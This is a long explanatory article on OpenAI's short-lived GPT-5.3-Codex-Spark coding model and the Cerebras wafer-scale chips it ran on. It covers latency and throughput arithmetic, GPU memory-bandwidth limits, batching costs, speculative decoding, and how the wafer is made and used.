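# GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and the Cerebras chips it ran on

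## What OpenAI released in February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (Codex-Spark for short) was a small language model for writing computer code. OpenAI released it on February 12, 2026 and retired it that September. Its selling point was its speed of more than 1,000 tokens per second. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, and averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 500-word page takes about two thirds of a second at that rate.

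Most large language models run on graphics chips (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates. Codex-Spark ran on chips from Cerebras, an American company whose processors each take up a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many separate chips. The business reporter 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI“去英伟达化”首个试验品退役，模型行业进入快速淘汰期*, described it as the first model that OpenAI put into regular service on anything other than Nvidia's GPUs. Codex-Spark was also the first product of a contract, later disclosed to be worth more than $20 billion, under which OpenAI buys computing capacity from Cerebras over several years. The preview lasted seven months and is of interest mainly because of that contract.

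### Who could use it, and on what terms

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes the model as a research preview, meaning that OpenAI was still testing it. ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use it through Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in the app, the command-line tool and an extension for the VS Code editor. Access was narrower than for the larger GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had made available a week earlier on every paid ChatGPT plan and on the web as well.

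OpenAI gave a few "design partners" access to Codex-Spark through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. It wanted to see how they would build the model into their own products. OpenAI promised to widen access over the following weeks, but in September 吕 still described the model as open to Pro users only. Willison (2026) remarked in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, that the model's price was unclear on release day.

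Because the hardware was specialized, OpenAI gave Codex-Spark its own rate limit, a cap on usage in a given period, and did not count its use against subscribers' standard allowance. The company warned that the limit might change with demand and that users might have to queue at busy times. It said the preview would let developers start experimenting while it and Cerebras added data-center capacity and prepared to run larger models on the same machines.

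The model handled only text, so a user could not, for example, paste in a screenshot of a broken web page and ask for a repair. Its context window, the most text it could take into account at once, was 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 English words. The user's instructions, the files the model had read and its own answers all had to fit in that window. There was room for many source files, but not for the whole code base of a large company. OpenAI called Codex-Spark the first in a family of ultra-fast models and said that larger models, longer contexts and input other than text would follow.

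Soon after release, OpenAI made the model about 30% faster, bringing it to more than 1,200 tokens per second, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at the company. Willison (2026) reposted Sottiaux's note on February 21.

### The larger relative

Codex-Spark was a smaller model than GPT-5.3-Codex, not the same model running on a different chip, as the name might suggest. Willison, who had early access, asked both to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format in which code describes a picture. Codex-Spark finished far sooner, but GPT-5.3-Codex drew a much better pelican. Codex-Spark also scored lower on coding benchmarks. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how it had derived Codex-Spark from GPT-5.3-Codex, or how large either model was.

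OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called it the company's first model to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI meant only that its staff had used early versions of the model to look for faults in its training run, manage its deployment and interpret test results. When users met odd failures, for instance, engineers had Codex help trace them to bugs in the software around the model. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the resulting headlines, "Codex built itself", an overstatement, since some other software firms were by then using AI for similar tasks. OpenAI's safety document for the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), judged that it did not reach "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a level at which the company's safety policy calls for extra safeguards.

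Under the same policy, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model was that capable. But it saw no plausible chance of Codex-Spark reaching the High threshold in cybersecurity or biology.

### From prompt to finished edit

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. The computer produces each new token by multiplying and adding with these weights. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes of memory. A smaller model has fewer weights, so the computer has less to fetch and calculate for each token.

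Codex is a coding agent, and Codex-Spark was one of the models it could use. A model by itself only produces text, and a coding agent is a program that turns that text into actions. The model writes a command, the agent runs it on the developer's files and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. If a user reports a spelling mistake on a web page, a plain chatbot prints a corrected line for the user to paste in, while an agent opens the file and corrects it.

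Suppose a developer places the cursor on a function called `calc` and asks Codex to rename it `invoice_total`. Codex combines this request with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the open file, which brings the prompt to 6,000 tokens. (The token counts and times in this example are illustrative round numbers.) The model first processes the whole prompt, a stage engineers call prefill. Since all the tokens are there from the start, the machine can work on many of them at the same time.

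Prefill produces the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far. If the developer later adds "and fix the comments too", the model only has to process the new tokens and can reuse the cached results for the earlier 6,000.

The next stage is decode, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must generate `invoice` before it can generate `_total`. Nvidia calls the two stages prompt processing and token generation. The time to first token is the delay between sending the request and seeing the first piece of the answer. If the network takes 0.1 seconds and prefill takes 0.6, the developer waits at least 0.7 seconds for any output, however fast the model writes afterwards.

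In this case, the model first writes a 40-token command that searches the project for `calc`. Codex runs the search and finds the name in four files. The results, another 900 tokens, go through prefill and join the cache. The model then writes 400 tokens of edits, and Codex applies them and returns 100 tokens of confirmation. Finally, the model writes a 60-token note listing the changed files.

Codex-Spark stops there because OpenAI set it up to make small, targeted edits and to run tests only if the user asks. If a fifth file builds the name `calc` from shorter strings, the search will miss it, and the developer may not find out until the program fails.

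How long did all that take? OpenAI estimated the duration of coding tasks by adding up four terms: output tokens divided by writing speed, prefill tokens divided by prefill speed, the time that the tools need, and network overhead. The model in the example writes 500 tokens and processes 7,000 in prefill. Let prefill run at 10,000 tokens per second, let the tools take half a second, and let each of the three exchanges over the network cost 0.1 seconds. At a writing speed of 1,000 tokens per second the sum is then

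0.5 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0 seconds.

At 100 tokens per second, the writing time rises from 0.5 to 5 seconds, the other times stay the same, and the total becomes 6.5 seconds. So a model that writes ten times as fast finishes this job a little over three times as fast. The speedup would be larger for a job with more writing and very small for one that spent most of its time running tests.

Those two seconds are the latency, which is how long one user waits. Throughput is how many tokens a machine produces per second for all its users, and a machine can be good at one and poor at the other. A machine that serves 50 people at 60 tokens per second each has a throughput of 3,000 tokens per second, and each user waits ten seconds for a 600-token answer. A second machine that serves two people at 1,000 tokens per second each has a throughput of only 2,000, but its users get an answer of the same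 length in 0.6 seconds. If both machines cost the same to run, the first produces cheaper tokens. OpenAI divided the work between its suppliers in a similar way. GPUs gave the most cost-effective tokens for broad use, and Cerebras was for work that demanded very low latency.

### Two modes of work

OpenAI meant the fast model to fill a gap. Its largest models had become good at long jobs, and the company said they could work for hours, days or even weeks without intervention. A developer might ask one to move an application from one database to another, then do something else until the change was finished. The model's writing speed matters less in such jobs because the developer isn't waiting at the screen.

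Much programming instead consists of small changes, each checked before the next. Someone adjusting the layout of a menu may change the spacing and look at the result twenty times. Cutting each round from 30 seconds to three would reduce the total wait from ten minutes to one. Willison thought a model this fast would let a programmer stay focused between requests. OpenAI designed Codex-Spark for this second mode, live collaboration, in which the user can interrupt or redirect the model while it works.

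The two models' roles overlapped somewhat. A week earlier, OpenAI had also advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as an interactive collaborator that reported on its progress and accepted new instructions while it worked. Codex-Spark shortened the wait for responses.

OpenAI expected the modes to blend over time, so that users would no longer have to choose one at the start. Codex would stay in quick conversation with the developer and hand longer work to sub-agents, which are model instances that carry out part of a task for another model. The developer in the example above could keep adjusting the menu while a sub-agent moved the database in the background. Codex could also split a broad task, such as searching forty files for the cause of a bug, among many models at once. OpenAI reasoned that as models become more capable, the speed of interaction becomes the bottleneck.

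The models became outdated sooner than OpenAI had planned. In April Romain Huet of OpenAI said, in a statement reposted by Willison (2026), that since GPT-5.4 the company had merged Codex and its main model into one system and no longer had a separate coding line. In June OpenAI removed GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers. One subscriber complained in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions* that the newer models used up an allowance far sooner, and was told that the old ones remained available through the API. By August OpenAI offered both speed and quality through Ultrafast, a paid speed tier that ran its full flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras machines. OpenAI retired Codex-Spark in September. Sottiaux attributed the decision to falling use and the arrival of clearly better models, according to 新智元's *OpenAI关停史上最快模型*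 (2026).

### Timeline

- January 14, 2026: OpenAI and Cerebras announce their partnership, for up to 750 megawatts of computing capacity.
- February 5, 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, which runs on Nvidia systems.
- February 12, 2026: OpenAI releases Codex-Spark as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers.
- February 21, 2026: Willison reposts Sottiaux's note that Codex-Spark now writes more than 1,200 tokens per second.
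- June 2, 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-5.3-Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, a date that 新智元 gives.
- August 13, 2026: Ultrafast appears, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing up to 750 tokens per second.
- About September 11, 2026: Sottiaux announces that Codex-Spark will retire the following week.
- December 1, 2026: Nvidia and Cerebras announce a multiyear collaboration in which Nvidia systems handle prefill and Cerebras systems handle decode.

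## Why language models write slowly on graphics chips

A GPU can multiply and add numbers far faster than its memory can supply them. Decode (writing the answer) needs many numbers but little arithmetic for each token, so memory speed limits how fast the model writes. Prefill (processing the prompt) does much more arithmetic for each number it reads from memory.

Most of these numbers are the model's weights. A GPU stores them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) puts the memory bandwidth of one modern stack, the amount of data it can deliver per second, at about 1,600 gigabytes per second. A standard memory module delivers about 50. The B200, the main data-center chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has 180 gigabytes of usable HBM and a total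 bandwidth of 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) per second, according to *NVIDIA B200* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips.

The processor also has some memory of its own, but far too little to keep the weights from one token to the next. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) puts this memory at 50 megabytes on the H100, the generation before Blackwell. So the GPU fetches the weights piece by piece, uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, and overwrites it with the next. Because each token depends on the one before it, the GPU has to finish one token and then fetch all the weights again for the next.

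In prefill, by contrast, the GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens, such as the 6,000 in the renaming example's prompt.

Engineers express the difference as the number of operations a program performs per byte it fetches. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts the break-even point of the H200, an H100 with faster memory, at about 206 operations per byte at 16-bit precision. Below that figure memory speed is the limit, and above it arithmetic is. The B200's break-even point is about 280 at the same precision. Decode for a single user performs only one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

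There are exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found in simulations that prefill depends more on memory when the prompt is very short (such as 64 tokens) or very long. Decode depends more on arithmetic when the GPU serves many users at once.

### The ceiling for one user

Since the GPU must read every active weight for each new token, a simple division gives the highest speed that one user can get:

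tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token, which is all of them in the simplest designs. Codex-Spark's size is unknown, so this example uses a hypothetical model with 20 billion active weights, stored at one byte each, on a single B200. The model must read 20 gigabytes for each token. At 8,000 gigabytes per second, that takes 2.5 milliseconds, or 400 tokens per second.

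One token takes 40 billion arithmetic operations, which the B200 can do in about 9 microseconds at 8-bit precision. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Nvidia researchers Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) likewise calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* that decode for a few users occupies 1% or less of a chip's arithmetic capacity. For the 6,000-token prompt, the same model needs about 53 milliseconds of arithmetic, while a single pass over the weights takes only 2.5 milliseconds.

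To write 1,000 tokens per second, the GPU would have to read the 20 gigabytes in one millisecond, which takes a bandwidth of 20 terabytes per second, two and a half times that of the B200. Alternatively, the model could read only 8 gigabytes per token. Nvidia lists 19.2 terabytes per second for Rubin, the successor to Blackwell now going into full production, and that would lift the ceiling to 960. (Cerebras instead keeps the weights in memory on the processor itself.)

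Ma and Patterson note that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. HBM's cost per unit of bandwidth rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary memory's fell.

### Sharing one read among many users

The GPU can use its idle arithmetic units by serving several people at once, which engineers call batching. If the server collects requests from ten users, the GPU fetches the first layer of weights, applies it to the latest token of each user's text, and then moves to the next layer. By the end of the pass, it has read the same 20 gigabytes but produced ten tokens instead of one.

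In Erdil's simplest version of the calculation, adding users slows nobody down until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at about 280 users for the example model on a B200. Specialized cloud companies rent out a B200 for $2.07 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. At that price, a million tokens would cost $1.44 with one user and about half a cent with 280. Beyond 280 users, adding more makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost.

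Real services slow down much sooner, mainly because of the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for the text so far. The GPU must read a user's whole cache for every new token, and users cannot share a cache unless their texts begin the same way. Suppose each user in the example has a context of 50,000 tokens and the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, or 5 gigabytes in total. In each pass, the GPU must then read 20 gigabytes of weights plus 5 gigabytes of cache for each user.

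| Users at once | Data read per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Chip rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 GB | 320 | 320 | $1.80 |
| 4 | 40 GB | 200 | 800 | $0.72 |
| 10 | 70 GB | 114 | 1,143 | $0.50 |
| 32 | 180 GB | 44 | 1,422 | $0.40 |

Adding the first few users saves the most money. Going from one user to four cuts the cost by 60%, while going from ten to 32 saves only another 20%. That second increase also makes each user's text appear less than half as fast, and it fills the memory.

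The assumed 5 gigabytes is moderate. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, reads 36 gigabytes of cache per token at a context of 100,000 tokens. With more than seven such users, the GPUs spend more time reading caches than reading weights. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token because it compresses the cache, but this requires more arithmetic. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) compared short chats with summarizing long documents. With long documents, the part of decode that reads the cache used 38.1% more of the memory's capacity, while the corresponding part of prefill used less. A coding agent's work is closer to summarizing long documents, since it accumulates files and tool results.

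On real machines, the trade-off between speed and cost is steep. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a setup in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, so each token took about 30 times as much GPU time. In replays of coding-agent sessions on a 72-GPU Blackwell rack, SemiAnalysis found that raising each user's speed from 135 to 187 tokens per second reduced the rack's throughput by a third.

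Efficiency falls fastest near the top speed. Davies and colleagues calculated that a system of 128 chips running Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, could write 2,059 tokens per second for one user. If the system instead wrote 1,913 tokens per second for each user and served as many users as it could at that speed, it would produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

The point a provider chooses on this curve depends on how much customers will pay for speed. Erdil found that market data from 2024 fit the assumption that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of speed, so customers would pay about eight times as much per token for twice the speed. Erdil inferred this from the prices and speeds on offer and did not survey customers.

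### Ways to go faster, and their costs

The most direct way to raise the ceiling is to split the model over several GPUs. With the example model on eight B200s, each chip reads only 2.5 gigabytes per token, all eight read at the same time, and the ceiling rises to 3,200 tokens per second. But each chip computes only part of every layer's result, so the chips have to exchange their parts and add them up before any of them can continue.

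If the model has 50 layers and each needs four exchanges, the number Erdil assumes, it makes 200 exchanges per token. Erdil's formula, which draws on the code of Nvidia's communication software, gives about 9 microseconds per exchange on eight GPUs. The exchanges then take 1.8 milliseconds per token and the reading takes 0.3, so the model writes about 470 tokens per second, compared with a ceiling of 400 on one GPU. The operator pays for eight chips to gain less than a fifth in speed for a single user, though the eight can serve far more people.

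Speed depends heavily on that delay. Davies and colleagues assume 0.2 microseconds for small groups of chips, which would let the same eight GPUs write about 2,800 tokens per second. But they were studying the best that hardware could achieve, and took the figure from other fast chips, not from GPUs in service. Even with such short delays, speed grows more slowly than the number of chips. In their model, Llama 3 405B runs nine times as fast on 128 chips as on eight, with 16 times the hardware.

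Erdil concludes that for short contexts, the delay in communication between chips limits the speed of large services more than memory bandwidth does. Doubling the bandwidth alone would shorten the wait for each token by 20% or less. Erdil points to Groq, another maker of specialized chips, whose processors had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but served models only two to three times as fast. An 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 24 H100s, and adding more makes it slower. A provider therefore cannot overcome the limited memory bandwidth of one GPU just by adding GPUs, because communication between them adds delay.

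GPUs also lose time between steps, because conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and each takes time to start and stop. SemiAnalysis examined GLM-5, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running on eight B200s. With weights stored at four bits each, bandwidth limits the system to 3,047 tokens per second. The best result with conventional software in its short-prompt tests was 256 tokens per second.

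TileRT, a software package that compiles all of decode into one continuously running program, reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200s with 8-bit weights. The best conventional software reached 136 at the same precision. But this version of TileRT serves only one request at a time on each eight-GPU server. It also supports few models, because engineers have to adapt it to each new design.

Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the amount of data the chips must read. Going from 16 bits to eight doubles the speed limit set by memory bandwidth but doesn't shorten the delays between chips. Erdil estimates that this change takes Llama 3 70B from 83 to 99 tokens per second, and that going to four bits takes it to 122. The cost per million tokens changes more sharply, falling from $0.70 to $0.37 and then $0.23, partly because the smaller weights need fewer GPUs.

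Rounding changes every weight slightly, which can make the model less accurate. Nvidia's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* reports that the 8-bit version of Maverick scored 38.3% on a coding benchmark, compared with 39.7% for the 16-bit original, but did slightly better on a set of science questions. SemiAnalysis reports that 4-bit versions of leading open models are about as accurate as 8-bit ones.

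Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one read of the weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all together, much as it would process a prompt. The large model accepts a drafted token if it gives that token at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to its own probability for the token divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, the large model discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement token, and the small model starts drafting again from there. Erdil notes that this produces text with exactly the same probabilities as the large model alone, so quality does not suffer.

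Suppose the large model accepts each token with a probability of 80%, and the small model drafts three at a time. One round then yields on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² = 2.44 tokens.

If the small model takes up 1 gigabyte, the B200 needs about 0.4 milliseconds to draft three tokens and 2.5 milliseconds to check them. With drafting, the example model writes about 850 tokens per second on a single chip, a little over twice as fast as without it. In Erdil's more detailed model, Llama 3.1 405B speeds up from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a slightly higher cost per token.

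How much time drafting saves depends on how predictable the text is. An edit that mostly copies existing lines and changes one name should be easier to draft than an unusual algorithm. Longer drafts save more checks but waste more work after a rejection, and Nvidia found that drafts of three tokens worked best for Llama 4 Maverick. Drafting also takes time, though Nvidia's engineers reduced this overhead from 25% to 18%.

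A model can also skip most of its weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights, but at one byte per weight it reads only about 42 gigabytes for each token. The GPUs still have to hold all 744 gigabytes, which takes at least five B200s, not counting memory for users' caches.

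Batching erodes this advantage, because different users' tokens need different experts. If a model uses one expert in 16 for each token and picks them at random, Erdil's formula implies that one user's token needs about 6% of the experts, a batch of 16 users needs 64%, and a batch of 64 needs nearly all of them. The experts are also usually on different chips, so the chips have to exchange more data. *FLINT* (2026), a proposal for adding flash memory to AI chips, found that when a model has to be spread over many chips, most of the synchronization delay comes from uneven demand for the experts, because the chips with less-used experts finish early and wait for the others.

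The simplest way to make GPUs write faster for each user is to serve fewer users at once, but this raises the cost per token. On one server with eight B200s, Nvidia got more than 1,000 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 4 Maverick, or 72,000 in total when it configured the server for maximum throughput. At $2.07 per chip per hour, a million tokens cost about $4.60 in chip rent with the single-user setup and six cents with the maximum-throughput one. The single-user setup also used 8-bit weights, a mixture-of-experts model and speculative decoding. OpenAI has since used GPUs in a similar way, and Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports writing speeds up to eight times those of the standard service.

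## How the Cerebras wafer speeds up writing

Cerebras keeps a model's weights in on-chip static random-access memory (SRAM), which is much faster than HBM. But SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte, so Cerebras makes its chips very large.

Codex-Spark ran on the third-generation Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE-3), a square chip 21.5 centimeters across with 4 trillion transistors. It has 900,000 small processors, called cores, and 44 gigabytes of SRAM. In its stock-market prospectus, Cerebras (2026) puts the memory bandwidth at 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second, 2,625 times that of a B200. At that rate, reading all 44 gigabytes takes about 2 microseconds, while a B200 takes 5.5 milliseconds to read the same amount from its HBM.

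The 21 petabytes per second is the combined speed of 900,000 separate memories, one for each core. Each core reads its own memory of about 49 kilobytes at roughly 23 gigabytes per second, but data stored elsewhere has to cross the chip from core to core. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of running language models on such chips, estimates that on a wafer with a million cores, a core can take up to 1,000 times as long to reach the most distant memory as to reach its own. The software therefore has to place each weight beside the core that will use it.

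### Making, powering and cooling the chip

A single exposure covers at most 858 square millimeters, so chip factories print a wafer one patch at a time and then saw the patches apart. The WSE-3 consists of 84 identical patches in a 12 by 7 grid. Cerebras runs wires across the strips where the saw would normally cut, so that the patches work as one chip (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*).

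Every wafer has some manufacturing flaws, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) assumes one flaw per 1,000 square millimeters, which gives 46 on a WSE-3. But each core measures only 0.05 square millimeters, so if every flaw disables one core, the wafer loses a little over 2 square millimeters. H100-sized chips cut from the same kind of wafer would lose about 360 square millimeters, because their cores are more than a hundred times larger.

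The wafer has 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras switches on 900,000, and its wiring can route data around dead ones. The 70,000 spare cores are far more than 46 flaws would require. Cerebras concedes that this example is simplified, since flaws can also hit other parts of the chip, and a cluster of them can disable it. Xie and colleagues report that nearly all the wafers are good enough to use. To achieve this, Cerebras orders new printing masks for the upper layers of wiring with each batch, which adds significantly to a wafer's cost of roughly $20,000.

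The chip draws about 25 kilowatts at around one volt, so it needs about 25,000 amperes of current. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, which describes the first generation, explains that a circuit board doesn't contain enough copper to carry that much current in from the edges. Cerebras instead mounts 84 power converters on the back of the board, one behind each patch, and feeds the current straight through the board.

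On the other side of the wafer, a copper plate with fine water channels presses against the silicon. The silicon and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, and across the wafer's 21.5-centimeter width the difference is enough to crack a normal chip package. To prevent this, the plate can slide over the wafer, and a flexible connector joins the wafer to the board. The finished machine, the CS-3, holds one wafer and takes up about half a rack.

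The wafer's cooling water has to enter at about 21 °C, according to Xie and colleagues, while Nvidia's large Blackwell racks accept water at up to 45 °C. Data centers can often produce the warmer water without refrigeration. The data center Cerebras uses in Oklahoma City has a large chiller plant.

### The path of one token

Before the first request arrives, the operator loads the weights onto one or more wafers, where they stay. Each layer of the model gets its own group of cores. If the model is too large for one wafer, Cerebras splits it at a boundary between layers and puts the remaining layers on the next wafer.

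A layer's weights form large tables of numbers. In He and colleagues' method, the software cuts each table into tiles and gives every core in the group one tile. The token reaches the layer as a list of several thousand numbers. Each core multiplies its part of the list by its tile to get a partial sum, and the cores then add up their partial sums to get the input for the next step.

This addition takes up much of the time. If 360 cores in a row pass a running total from neighbor to neighbor, the process takes about 360 steps. A method by He and colleagues adds up small groups first and then combines the groups' totals, which takes around 40 steps. Their version of the whole operation ran up to 4.6 times as fast as the one Cerebras supplied.

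After the last layer on a wafer, the list of numbers travels to the next wafer. A list of 8,000 two-byte numbers is 16 kilobytes, which the CS-3's 150 GB/s connection can carry in about a tenth of a microsecond. The connection's delay is much longer, at 5 microseconds according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026).

The weights themselves could not be sent through the CS-3's connection during decode, because sending 120 gigabytes of them for one user would take 0.8 seconds for every token. Cerebras does send weights to the wafer when it trains large models. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a single WSE-3 is enough for a model with 10 trillion weights, because a separate memory unit can hold them and send them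 layer by layer. This works in training because the chip can apply each weight to a great deal of text before the next ones arrive.

After the last layer produces a token, the process starts again at the first layer. At 1,000 tokens per second, each cycle can take at most one millisecond. Suppose a model has 50 layers on three wafers. The two crossings between wafers and the return to the first take 15 microseconds in total, which leaves about 20 microseconds for each layer.

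With a single user, two thirds of the hardware is always idle, because while the token is on the second wafer, the first and third are unused. Cerebras can fill the gap with other users' tokens, as on an assembly line. Three users can then each get 1,000 tokens per second from the same three wafers without slowing each other down. The same gaps occur within a wafer, where each group of cores is idle while the others process their layers. Such gaps reduced chip use fivefold in the work of He and colleagues, by their estimate.

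### How many wafers a model needs

A model with 120 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 120 gigabytes. Two wafers hold 88 gigabytes and three hold 132, so the model needs at least three. Three wafers leave 12 gigabytes for users' KV caches.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The last column assumes 5 microseconds for each crossing, including the return to the first wafer.

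| Weights in the model | Bytes per weight | Memory for weights | Fewest wafers | Left for KV cache | Crossing time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2 | 40 GB | 1 | 4 GB | none |
| 120 billion | 0.5 | 60 GB | 2 | 28 GB | 0.01 ms |
| 120 billion | 1 | 120 GB | 3 | 12 GB | 0.015 ms |
| 405 billion | 2 | 810 GB | 19 | 26 GB | 0.095 ms |
| 1.2 trillion | 1 | 1,200 GB | 28 | 32 GB | 0.14 ms |
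| 5 trillion | 1 | 5,000 GB | 114 | 16 GB | 0.57 ms |

Xie and colleagues believe that Codex-Spark has the same architecture as gpt-oss-120B, a model with about 120 billion weights that OpenAI made freely available in 2025. They also believe that GPT-5.3-Codex is more than ten times as large. If these outside estimates are right, the row for 1.2 trillion weights gives the minimum number of wafers GPT-5.3-Codex would need at one byte per weight. A mixture-of-experts model of that size would need as many wafers as a dense one.

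A real service needs more than these minimums. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, as in the earlier GPU example, the 12 gigabytes left over on three wafers hold 120,000 tokens, less than one full Codex-Spark context of 128,000. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from popular coding agents and found a median length of 96,300 tokens, or 9.6 gigabytes of cache at the same rate. Three wafers would therefore have room for only one typical request, but keeping all three busy takes at least three requests. A fourth wafer would make room for five.

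The cache also has to be spread evenly, since each core has so little memory. He and colleagues first tried the method that GPU software uses, which adds each new token's results at the end of the cache. With Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the cores at that end were full after 382 tokens, while most others still had space. When every core instead passed some of its older entries to a neighbor, the same wafer could hold 137,548 tokens.

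When a user pauses, Cerebras can move the cache to a companion server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory. Bringing 9.6 gigabytes back through the connections of four wafers takes about 16 milliseconds, enough time for the model to write 16 tokens. An occasional transfer therefore adds little delay, but the cache can't stay on the server while the model writes, because the model reads it for every token.

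### Speeds on the same hardware

Cerebras launched the WSE-3 in March 2024 as a chip for training models and began offering it for inference, the running of finished models, that summer. At the Hot Chips conference that year, Cerebras (2024) reported 450 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 70B, measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The fastest H100 system in the comparison ran at about a fifth of that speed. Cerebras later raised its speed to 2,100 tokens per second with new software on the same hardware. In November 2024, it ran the much larger Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens per second with 16-bit weights.

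Cognition, which makes coding agents, offered its coding model SWE-1.5 on Cerebras machines in October 2025 at up to 950 tokens per second. Codex-Spark's speed of 1,000 to 1,200 tokens per second was therefore not new for the hardware, and gpt-oss-120B ran faster, at 1,735 tokens per second in April 2026.

In its prospectus, Cerebras advertises answers "up to 15 times faster" than those of leading GPU-based systems. That matches the result for Llama 3.3 70B, which ran at 2,457 tokens per second on Cerebras and 164 on the fastest of four other cloud services. For gpt-oss-120B, the best competitor reached 458 tokens per second, and Cerebras was less than four times as fast. Cerebras measured its own speeds and took the others from Artificial Analysis. These are also speeds of services as sold to customers, and a cloud company may well set up its GPUs to produce tokens cheaply, whereas Nvidia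 set up its GPUs for speed in its Llama 4 Maverick test.

"WaferLLM: Large Language Model Inference at Wafer Scale" makes a more controlled comparison, between a WSE-2 (the previous generation, with 40 gigabytes of SRAM) and one Nvidia A100. TSMC makes both chips with the same generation of technology. Running Llama 3 8B, the wafer generated 2,480 tokens per second and the GPU 78. Energy per token is a fairer measure, since the wafer is many times larger and draws far more power. The GPU used only 1.4 times as much energy per token as the wafer, and it would have done better if it had processed requests in batches.

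The experiment also shows how much speed depends on software. The same model on the same wafer generated 9 tokens per second when run with Ladder, a program that translates models for chips with one shared memory.

Even 2,480 tokens per second is a tiny fraction of what the memory allows. The model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, which the WSE-2 could in theory read more than a million times per second. Memory bandwidth is therefore no longer the limit, and the chip spends most of its time moving partial results between cores and waiting for other layers. When He and colleagues increased the number of cores from about 176,000 to 436,000, decode slowed from 2,700 to 2,243 tokens per second because the results had farther to travel.

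The study's larger models, with 34 and 72 billion weights, did not fit on one WSE-2, so He and colleagues measured a few layers and scaled up the results. Their figure of 840 tokens per second for the 72-billion-weight model therefore leaves out any crossings between wafers, which makes it an incomplete guide to Codex-Spark. ServeTheHome's figure for the delay suggests that the crossings would make little difference with a handful of wafers.

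### What the speed costs

A wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory. One current stack of HBM holds 36, and Nvidia's latest Blackwell GPUs have eight stacks each. The gap is likely to grow because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking as chipmaking advances. The WSE-3 has about 50% more transistors than the WSE-2 but only 10% more memory. In August 2026 Cerebras announced the WSE-3 Turbo, which The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* describes as the existing chip at twice the clock speed. It still has 44 gigabytes, but it halves the calculation time for each layer and cuts the delay between wafers to 2 microseconds. For the 5-trillion-parameter model in the table, crossings between wafers would take 0.23 milliseconds per token instead of 0.57.

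The connection between wafers is slow because of how Cerebras makes them. All 84 patches have to be identical for their wires to meet. To add more network ports at the edge, Cerebras would have to put them in every patch, and most would be in the middle of the wafer, where no cable can reach them. The extra ports would also take space from the cores and block the paths between cores.

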